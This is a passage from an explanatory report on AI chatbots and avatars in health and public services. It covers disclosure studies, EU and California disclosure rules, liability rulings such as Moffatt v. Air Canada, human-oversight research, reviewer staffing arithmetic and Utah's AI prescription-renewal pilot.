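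A hospital or ministry can sort its messages in a similar way. An avatar suits information that is the same for everyone, such as how to renew a passport or prepare for a scan. News about what will happen to a particular person should come from someone accountable for it, and the people most affected should hear it before the public does. Caroline Isaacs, who runs the campaign group Just Communities Arizona, told Tucson Spotlight that families often learn from the news that a relative has died in prison. Officials would fix that by phoning the family first, not by choosing a different avatar.

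In another Arizona case, an avatar spoke as Christopher Pelkey, who was shot dead at a traffic light in 2021. At the sentencing of his killer, Gabriel Horcasitas, Pelkey's family played a video that combined real recordings with an AI-generated Pelkey, who expressed forgiveness in words that Pelkey's sister had imagined. The avatar first introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI", as WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses his killer* reports.

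The judge praised the video, treated the forgiveness as coming from Pelkey's heart and sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered that Horcasitas be resentenced (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the court accepted the genuine footage but found the synthetic part unreliable, because it presented the sister's words as the victim's. Saying that AI had made the video did not fix this problem.

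The ruling concerns fairness at sentencing and doesn't govern a hospital's information video, but its reasoning is still useful there. From a label such as "made with AI", viewers learn how the picture was produced but not whose words they are hearing. If a hospital gives an avatar the face of its chief surgeon, patients will take the script as the surgeon's advice, so the surgeon should approve every version of it. Ukraine's ministry faced a milder form of this problem because it modelled Shi on the singer Rosalie Nombre. It stressed that the two were different people and that only the avatar gave official statements.

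### A therapist behind the face

In AVATAR therapy, a treatment for people who hear distressing voices, a therapist controls the avatar throughout. The patient first helps create an avatar whose face and voice resemble the one they hear. The therapist then speaks to the patient both as themselves and, through software that changes their voice, as the avatar. At first the avatar repeats the kind of abuse the patient usually hears. As the patient learns to answer back, the therapist makes the avatar back down.

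In the AVATAR2 trial, Garety, Edwards and colleagues randomly assigned 345 people with psychosis to a brief version of AVATAR therapy, an extended version or usual care alone (*Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*, 2024). The brief version had six sessions and followed a standard plan, while the extended version had 12 and drew on the patient's own history.

After 16 weeks, both versions had reduced distress more than usual care had, by 0.38 standard deviations for the brief version and 0.58 for the extended one. By 28 weeks the differences had shrunk to 0.22 and 0.38 and were no longer statistically significant. Only the extended version made the voices less frequent at both points. The researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the therapy.

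The trial cannot show how much the avatar itself contributed, because patients on usual care alone didn't get the same hours with a therapist. An earlier trial by Craig and colleagues (2018) compared the therapy with supportive counselling in 150 people. The avatar group did better at 12 weeks, but by 24 weeks the two groups were about equal.

Every patient knew who was speaking. They had met the therapist, helped to design the avatar's face and could hear the therapist speak out of character between the avatar's lines. Their distress still fell, which is a reason to doubt that an avatar works only if people forget about the person behind it, at least when they have chosen the arrangement and understand its purpose.

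Automating the therapist's part would be a much larger change than automating a ministry's announcements. Hudon and colleagues (2022) in Montreal trained software to sort the remarks in transcripts of a similar therapy by theme. That could help therapists review their sessions, but the software doesn't talk to patients. A language model could supply the avatar's lines, but AVATAR2 would be poor evidence that it was safe, much as the trial of the eating disorder chatbot Tessa was poor evidence about the version that later gave diet advice. The therapist judges from moment to moment how much abuse a patient can bear. A model that got this wrong would be using the voice the patient fears most, so a therapist would at least have to watch every session and be able to stop it at once.

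### When people don't know that AI helped

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, announced that about 4,000 people had received support written with the help of GPT-3. Volunteers on Koko answer short messages from strangers in distress. During the experiment, they could send the model's draft, edit it or write their own reply. Morris said people rated the AI-assisted messages higher and got them in half the time, but that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them. Koko withdrew the feature.

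Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without their consent. Morris replied that the feature was optional and that everyone had known about it while it was live. The second claim is hard to reconcile with his remark about what happened once people learned of it. He announced the results on Twitter without publishing the data, so the episode is better evidence of how angry people become about hidden AI than of how much disclosure reduces a message's value.

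Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues at Duke University measured that reduction more carefully in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025). They surveyed more than 1,400 members of the Duke health system's patient advisory group, who read replies to imaginary patient messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer. AI had written some of the replies and clinicians had written the others. Some replies were labelled as written by AI or by a clinician, and the rest had no label.

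Participants preferred the AI replies, which were longer and more detailed. On a five-point scale, they were about 0.3 points more satisfied with the AI replies and felt about 0.4 points more cared for. Telling them that AI had written a reply reduced their satisfaction by only about 0.1 points, and more than three-quarters were satisfied whatever they were told. On these figures, a hospital could tell patients when AI wrote a reply with little loss of satisfaction.

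The participants were volunteers with no real lump or side effect to worry about, and they might mind more if the message concerned their own cancer. The contrast with Koko may also reflect a real difference in what people want from a reply. A patient who asks for a repeat prescription mainly wants the right answer, whereas someone who tells a stranger about their loneliness partly wants to know that another person took the trouble to reply. If AI wrote the reply, disclosing this will disappoint them. That is a poor argument for hiding the AI, because the message would comfort them only while they were mistaken about who wrote it.

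### When people don't know that staff are there

The opposite case, in which staff work behind a chat window labelled as a chatbot, gets less attention, though many services do this. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, tested what happens when customers learn about the staff. They studied a telecommunications company's chat service that introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". The software answered a message by itself if it was more than 95% confident that it had recognised the request. Otherwise an employee approved its suggestion, edited it or wrote a new answer. Employees stepped in during 61% of the chats.

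Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four groups. The first group saw a notice at the start saying that if the chatbot didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message and give you an answer". The second was told about a colleague only when one stepped in. The third was told both times, and the fourth was told only to wait while the service looked for an answer.

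| What customers learned about staff | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee minutes per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Notice at the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Notice when an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| Both notices | 8.9 | 1.26 | 1.05 |

Customers who saw the first notice wrote longer, more natural sentences, while others typed something closer to a search query. The software understood the longer messages less well, so it passed more of them to staff. Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that disclosure raised the cost of staff involvement by 38% to 70%. It didn't make customers more likely to get their problem solved.

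Writing style can't explain all the results in the table. Customers who saw only the second notice wrote messages of almost the same length as those who saw no notice, yet employees sent them over a third more replies. These customers may have kept talking once they knew a person was there. Customers who saw the notice at the start were also more likely to ask for an employee, though only about 3% of all chats included this request.

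A second experiment, with 288 people who tested an imaginary company's chat, suggests why customers changed how they wrote. Those who learned about staff worried more about making a good impression, scoring between 3.5 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.7 for those who did not. No staff were actually involved. The researchers delayed a message by 50 seconds to make it look as though someone had stepped in, and explained this afterwards. Most participants said they would want to know about human involvement, and participants said they would feel fooled if they found out later.

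The extra workload is probably smaller today, because current language models handle full sentences well, unlike the 2019 software. For a hospital, longer messages may even help. A chatbot can easily give a wrong answer to "Missed tablet", whereas a patient who writes as if to a person might mention that she started the medicine 12 days ago. Users' worry about making a good impression is a bigger problem. A customer has little reason to be embarrassed by a telephone bill, but a patient who has stopped taking HIV medication or who drinks every morning might not say so.

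### Why someone confiding in a machine needs to know

That risk gives services a motive to keep quiet about their staff. The experiment with the virtual interviewer suggested that people confide more when they believe only software is listening. But someone who tells "an automated chatbot" something because they think nobody else will hear it has chosen their audience, and an organisation that hides its staff's involvement overrides that choice.

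Who reads a message can matter a great deal to the person writing it. In a small town, the adviser who reads a message about debt may live on the user's street. A mother who describes hitting her child may be writing to someone with a duty to report it. A tenant who mentions an unregistered lodger to a housing chatbot might not have told a housing officer. In each case the organisation may have good reasons to act on what it reads, but users should know that it might before they decide what to say.

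Vague disclosure can also mislead people in the opposite direction. "Staff may read this conversation" is true even if staff only check a sample next month, but a woman who writes at midnight that her husband has a knife could reasonably take it to mean that help is coming. The notice therefore has to include whether and when staff read conversations. If nobody reads them at night, the service should tell people who write during those hours.

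An organisation that fears losing people's confidence can limit staff access to conversations instead of hiding it. It can have staff open a conversation only after an alert, remove names from the sample that reviewers check, or offer general information in a chat that it doesn't store. Each of these measures lets it truthfully make a more reassuring promise.

### What the EU and California require

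Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Users must be told clearly, no later than the start of the interaction. Housing chatbots and conversational avatars both need this notice. The more realistic an avatar's face is, the harder it is to argue that users can obviously tell it is AI.

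Under a separate rule in Article 50, an organisation that publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. An avatar with a real surgeon's face could easily qualify. It is less clear whether an invented presenter like Daniel would, since he resembles nobody in particular.

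Organisations must also disclose that AI wrote a text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. A European court that copied Arizona could therefore publish a news release drafted by ChatGPT without a label, once the court had approved it. The exception covers only text, so if an avatar that counts as a deepfake reads out the release, the court still has to label the video.

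Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. These marks help software detect the content, but viewers don't see them, so they don't replace a notice.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each communication must include a disclaimer saying that AI generated it, along with clear instructions for reaching a person. The disclaimer must appear at the start of a letter or email, throughout a chat or video, and at the beginning and end of an audio message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

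Neither Article 50 nor AB 3030 requires an organisation to tell people that staff are reading a conversation with a chatbot. A service could comply with both while letting its users believe that no person was reading what they wrote. Privacy law may require more, so an organisation shouldn't assume that a notice about AI is enough.

### Whether weak review should remove the label

AB 3030 exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed", so most of the AI drafts that US doctors now send through patient portals can arrive without a label. Under the EU rules, a patient would probably get no notice about a draft that a clinician released either, because the system interacts with the clinician rather than the patient.

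The exemption has sensible reasons behind it. It encourages hospitals to have someone read the messages. A doctor who reads a draft and chooses to send it adopts it as their own advice, as they would a colleague's draft or a standard letter. And if every message carried a warning, patients would soon ignore it, or might distrust advice that a doctor had checked properly.

All of this assumes that the doctor has really checked the draft. But Biro and colleagues found that doctors can edit a faulty draft and still leave the error in. Such a message would qualify for the exemption and reach the patient without a label. A doctor who approves a draft with a quick click also gets the same exemption as one who reads it carefully, because nobody outside the hospital can tell the difference.

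Restoring the disclaimer would help patients less than restoring the instructions for reaching a person. The disclaimer would look the same on a faulty message as on a sound one, so the patient on rivaroxaban could not learn from it that her dose was wrong. With the instructions, she could ask someone before taking the tablets if the reply seemed odd or differed from the leaflet in the box. The weakest part of the exemption is that it removes those instructions along with the disclaimer.

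The exemption is therefore sound as a rule about responsibility, since a licensed provider has taken on the message and can answer for it. But it is only as reliable a sign of accuracy as the review itself, and the law sets no standard for the review. A hospital can easily do more than the law requires. It can include a way to reach a person in every message, reviewed or not, and omit the AI label only where its reviewers have caught most of the errors planted in tests. Keeping the label on every message may be simpler, since it bothered patients in the Duke study so little.

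### Wording for three arrangements

These notices are starting points, and nobody has tested them on users. Each is accurate only if the service works as described.

**A clinician approves each AI draft.** The notice goes at the top of the message:

> An AI system drafted this message. Maria Lopez, pharmacist, read it and decided to send it. If anything is unclear or doesn't match your leaflet, call the pharmacy on [number] before you change what you take.

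"Read it and decided to send it" describes what Lopez did, whereas "Verified by a pharmacist" would imply more certainty than most review can provide and might stop a patient from questioning a mistake.

**A chatbot answers, and staff can read along and take over.** The notice appears before the user types anything, and a short version stays on the screen:

> You are chatting with an AI system. From 9 to 5 on weekdays, our advisers can read this chat as it happens and may join it. At other times nobody is watching, but an adviser may read it later. If you are in danger now, call [emergency number].

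When an adviser steps in, the user needs a second message: "Sam, a housing adviser, has read this chat and is now replying. The AI system has stopped." If the AI later resumes, the service should announce that too. Gnewuch and colleagues found that customers wrote in much the same way whether the notice mentioned the chatbot's lack of knowledge or used neutral wording, so the service need not apologise for the software. An avatar should also speak these notices, because a user watching its face may not read the text beside it.

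**An avatar reads a text that staff have approved.** The label stays in the picture for the whole video:

> Computer-generated presenter. Ministry staff wrote and approved this text on [date]. The presenter cannot answer questions. Current version and contact details: [address].

If an AI system drafted the text, the second sentence should become "An AI system drafted this text, and ministry staff approved it on [date]." The address should lead to a page that the ministry keeps up to date. If the rules change after the recording, the ministry should put a notice at the top of that page and take down the old video, though it can't recall copies that people have already shared.

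## Who answers for the conversation, and what they need to do the job

If a notice names the pharmacist who read a message, the patient knows whom to call, but the notice doesn't determine who has to put things right if the message was wrong. The best-known ruling on that question concerns an airline ticket.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests made after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied within a week and got no refund. In February 2023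 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

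To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, its information was wrong or misleading, it had been careless, Moffatt reasonably relied on the information, and Moffatt lost money as a result. The airline argued that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should know that one part of a website is more reliable than another, or have to check one against the other. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

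Moffatt had also called the airline on the day of the death, and an employee quoted a fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed applying after the trip. Having a person available didn't correct the chatbot's mistake.

### What later rulings add

The decision settles less than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" and found its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers could not say what precautions would have been enough. The airline also relied on contract terms it did not supply, so it remains unclear whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

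PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* overstates the ruling in reporting that it made companies liable for whatever their AI systems tell customers. Rivers found that this airline had been careless. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

A German case comes closer to health care. A medical practice's chatbot told a user that its two doctors, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered an appointment. Neither had that qualification. The practice argued that the software worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on correct material. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the practice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party.

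After the complaint, the practice stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter, and the court took this as proof that the practice could control the chatbot. The court also relied on the practice's decision to put the chatbot on its website, so an organisation would be unwise to conclude that it is safer with a chatbot it can't change. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not yet final, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed.

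Later that month a Munich court, LG München I (2026), held a search engine operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated summaries, which the court treated as the operator's own content. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the operator was Google and that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

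These rulings concern a refund, a professional title and companies' reputations, and none of them decides who must compensate a patient who follows wrong medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. His lawsuit is against the company that built the chatbot. A hospital that offers a chatbot to its own patients should expect to face the argument from *Moffatt*, since patients have at least as much reason as airline customers to rely on what they are told.

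Organisations can insure against some of these claims. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched cover in May 2025 for businesses sued over underperforming AI products. An insurer can pay the damages, but it can't correct a patient's dose or explain what happened.

### Blaming the nearest person

A court may hold the hospital liable while the hospital blames its pharmacist. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

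One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the most extreme angles, the computer classified the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

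A pharmacist can end up in a similar position. If the reply about the missed tablet harms the patient, the record will show that the pharmacist approved the message but not that the screen left out the date treatment began.

Elish accepts that operators make mistakes and that somebody has to answer for them, but objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's or the manager's. In Elish's counterexample, the manufacturer was blamed after the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had worked on the cause for months before the public heard of it. Elish studied a few well-known accidents and how people perceived them, not legal liability, so the article can't show how often the wrong person is blamed.

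*Don't blame me* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that blame keeps reviewers careful. In its experiment, participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. Putting someone's name on a form may not even make that person feel responsible.

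### Checks that people cannot carry out

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues more broadly that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies assign to them, and that the policies then make faulty systems look safe enough to use. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents Green examined, 20 restricted decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

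In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the suppliers, who chose to use the software, more responsible than the officers. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people objected, it described the algorithm as only a second opinion for staff to review.

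Green's evidence comes largely from risk scores and other predictions, and human checking works better for some tasks. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught errors. They also describe software that offers a short list of answers, which contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has one entry, the software decides, and otherwise a person picks from it. For certain tasks, people who chose from such a list did better than people who chose freely. This could help staff sort messages by subject, but nobody can list every acceptable reply to a frightened patient. In Biro's study of written medical advice, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, which supports Green.

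Green also openly limits this objection to human oversight in the sense of a person's judgement at the moment software makes a particular decision. The objection therefore applies to the pharmacist at the approval screen, but not directly to the person who decides whether the chatbot may answer dosing questions at all. Green's proposal gives that person's decision more weight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, show evidence that the planned human checks work, and get approval through a public process. Small charities have no city council to approve their chatbots, but they can publish the same justification and ask the people they serve to comment.

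Better checking would not answer all of Green's concerns. Suppose a benefits office sets up its chatbot to discourage people from applying. A reviewer could make sure every sentence was accurate, and the chatbot would still keep families from money they were entitled to. The review would also make the chatbot harder to criticise, because the office could say that a person checks every message.

### When responsibility is real

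Sterz and colleagues offer a way to tell whether an overseer is responsible in more than name. They argue that overseers are morally responsible if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, and control over their own actions. To be effective, they must also intend to reduce the risk. For a chatbot service, these ideas lead to six practical conditions.

The named person responsible for the service needs authority to stop it. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. A manager who can only send the supplier a request has a pseudo-option if the supplier takes three days to reply. The organisation can test this, without warning anyone, by asking the manager to suspend dosing advice one morning and timing how long it takes.

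Knowledge requires both competence in the subject and a view of the whole conversation. A housing adviser who can see every message still can't judge a reply about the blood thinner rivaroxaban. The named person doesn't have to read every conversation but must be able to open any of them.

Reviewers also need enough time, and they must be able to disagree without being punished. A hospital penalises every correction if it ranks pharmacists by drafts released per hour, or if it asks for a written explanation only when they override a draft. Green mentions such explanations, along with a supervisor's approval, as practices worth testing. It would be fairer to ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, including ones where the pharmacist released the draft unchanged.

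The last condition, that the organisation stays liable, follows from Elish's and Green's criticisms. A hospital that has to pay for errors has a financial reason to provide better screens and more time. If it could pass liability to the pharmacist, both would cost it money without saving it any.

People can owe an explanation for harm they could not have prevented. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the person in charge of an AI system stays morally answerable whether or not the formal checks took place. For example, a hospital director may owe a patient an explanation for an error nobody could have caught, without deserving blame for it. The paper also warns that oversight will fail in practice if it demands too much of someone who lacks support, so a director who accepts the duty to explain must also pay for reviewers.

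Meeting these conditions makes it fairer to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't prove that they will catch errors. The physicians in Biro's study were qualified, could see the patient's message and were free to edit the draft. Sterz and colleagues could reply that a fluent draft had left the physicians without the knowledge they needed. That may be true, but then nobody can tell from a job description whether a reviewer knows enough.

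### Dividing the duties

A safe service needs more than one named person, because no one person can do all the work. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that detects bleeding in brain scans. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, while clinical safety officers watch for gradual changes in the software's performance. A chatbot service could divide the work as follows.

| Who | What they do | What they answer for |
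|---|---|---|
| Builder | Documents what it has tested, gives notice of changes, supplies full records and a stop control that works | Defects, and changes it did not announce |
| Deploying organisation | Chooses which conversations the chatbot may handle, tests it in its own service, pays for review, appoints the named person | Everything the service tells users, including correction and compensation |
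| Supervising professional | Sets the rules for advice, takes difficult cases, checks how well reviewers perform | Whether the rules are sound, and their own decisions |
| Reviewer | Reads the assigned messages, corrects them, refuses to release what they cannot check | The care they took with the facts they had |

In the case of the missed tablet, the hospital owes the patient a correction whatever the cause. If the supervising pharmacist approved the general rule for all medicines, that pharmacist has to explain why. The reviewer is at fault only if the screen showed the start date and they ignored it. If an update from the builder cut the link to the treatment record without notice, the hospital can try to recover its costs from the builder.

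The patient should not have to work out who is responsible. A contract can settle who ultimately pays, but the patient needs only one place to complain. In the German case, the medical practice lost even though a contractor had developed and trained the chatbot.

The people in the table also have to talk to each other. A reviewer who corrects the same mistake about rivaroxaban ten times has protected ten patients, but a less careful reviewer may miss it for the eleventh. Reviewers need to be able to report repeated mistakes to someone with the power to change the system.

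### How a budget decides the quality of review

Suppose a hospital group's chatbot drafts 2,000 replies a day and a clinician must approve each one. If a proper check takes three minutes, the checks take 100 hours a day. Each clinician has 6.5 working hours after breaks and meetings, so the group needs about 15 clinicians. At 45 seconds per draft, the same drafts would take 25 hours, or about four clinicians.

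In general, the number of people needed is

*Nm* / 60*h*

where *N* is the number of drafts a day, *m* the minutes per draft and *h* the working hours per person. Managers often use the formula in reverse without noticing. They hire the staff they can afford, and the number of staff then determines how long each draft gets. The last column of the table assumes that a reviewer reads 240 words a minute and does nothing else.

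| Reviewers on duty | Time per draft | Words they could read |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47 seconds | 187 |
| 8 | 94 seconds | 374 |
| 12 | 140 seconds | 562 |
| 15 | 176 seconds | 702 |

If the patient's message is 100 words long and the draft reply is 200, reading both takes 75 seconds. Four reviewers wouldn't have time to finish reading, and eight would have 19 seconds left per message to open the treatment record, think and make a correction. The hospital would still log 2,000 approved drafts a day at any of these staffing levels. If the finance department funds only four posts, it is deciding that nobody will check the dates, even though its staff may not know what rivaroxaban is.

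Review time can also start out adequate and then shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. If messages increase by a fifth and the hospital keeps its 15 reviewers, each draft gets 146 seconds instead of 176.

Full cover requires more employees than the number on duty each day. If messages arrive every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, keeping 15 reviewers on duty requires about 25 employees. Messages also arrive unevenly, so reviewers will have to hurry on Monday mornings even if their average workload is manageable.

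A hospital that can afford only four reviewers would do better to have them check 520 drafts a day at three minutes each than all 2,000 at 47 seconds each. The reviewers could take the messages about doses and urgent symptoms, and the hospital could handle the other 1,480 with fixed scripts or review afterwards. If more than 520 messages a day need approval, the chatbot should not draft replies to all of them. The three minutes are an assumption, so the hospital should first measure how many planted errors its reviewers miss at different speeds. It can then set the time per draft, and from that calculate how many reviewers it needs.

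### What the work does to reviewers

Reviewing can be both monotonous and upsetting. A reviewer may read 60 sound replies about repeat prescriptions and then open a message from a patient who wants to die. Sterz and colleagues note that oversight stops working if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

Automation can also concentrate the distress. Suppose a helpline worker answers 40 messages a day, two of them distressing. If a chatbot takes over the routine messages and passes on only the distressing ones, the same worker might deal with 15 of those a day, with no easy conversations in between. A manager who looked only at the number of messages would think the job had become lighter.

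There is little direct evidence about people who review chatbot conversations, so the nearest comparison is with social media moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to US moderators who said that the violent and abusive material they reviewed had damaged their mental health. The settlement did not establish that the work caused the damage, and moderators see images and videos as well as text. Even so, a helpline would be careless to assume that reading chatbot conversations is harmless.

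Working through an avatar might partly protect staff. Nakano, Kanda and colleagues (2025), in *Cybernetic Avatars and Society*, hypothesize that rude customers upset remote workers less than workers who face them in person, but they give no data. They also expect that remote workers will find it easier to ignore customers, and that situations could escalate when workers are tired, stressed or upset. An exhausted reviewer on a crisis line could therefore endanger users too.

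Nakano and colleagues recommend functions that prevent customers from harassing the worker, such as by detecting bad behaviour and admonishing the customer. That may suit a convenience store, but a helpline should be more cautious because a person in crisis may swear or make threats, and an automatic reprimand could drive them away.

A service can reduce the strain by mixing routine work with distressing conversations, limiting the hours reviewers spend on the distressing ones, and letting them pass a case to a colleague without giving a reason. Reviewers should also be able to talk to someone after a bad conversation and, where privacy allows, find out whether the user got help. These precautions are based more on common sense than on trials with chatbot reviewers, and they take paid time. If each reviewer in the hospital example spends one of the 6.5 hours away from the screen, 100 hours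 of checking requires about 18 people instead of 15.

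## Relaxing oversight in stages and checking that it works

A hospital that pays 18 people to check a chatbot's drafts will want to know when it can check less. The obvious plan is to start with a person approving everything, then reduce the checking in steps as long as nothing goes wrong. Utah is trying this with an AI system that renews prescriptions, and its published documents show what the plan includes and leaves out.

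### Utah's three phases

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that interviews patients online and renews prescriptions they already have. The law reserves this work for licensed professionals, so Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed not to enforce some rules during a trial. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the launch in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

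Patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their medicine, and the software looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a treatment.

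The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

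Published accounts of the first phase differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review 250 decisions in each drug class, and a state spokesperson told MedPage Today (2026) the same. But the agreement refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system", which is 250 patients in total, with no separate count for each class. All three parties signed it in October 2025, although its title still includes the word "draft". The state can amend the procedure in writing, so the spokesperson may have had a stricter practice in mind.

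The agreement requires physicians to review all cases in the second phase, not the 10% that Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the company will check.

The list of permitted medicines has about 190 entries. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It includes rivaroxaban, the blood thinner in the missed-tablet example.

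The AI must pass a case to a physician if the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also send it to a physician.

Every month, Doctronic must report to the state how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

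The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for moving to the next phase. The state has said that Doctronic must first show "consistent safety." Without thresholds, officials will have to decide what counts as consistent after they have seen the results, while the company is waiting to expand.

### The first five months

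Utah published results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare also gives a figure of 97%, which is the share of cases in which at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

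Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this necessary | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this overcautious | 87 |

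The 91% is the better figure to quote because getting a second opinion only on the refusals can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved, they would probably have questioned some of those too.

Neither article gives the number of cases behind the percentages. If there were 250, the AI would have recommended renewal in 180 of them, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 95%.

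About three months after the launch, the state reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

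### The call for a halt

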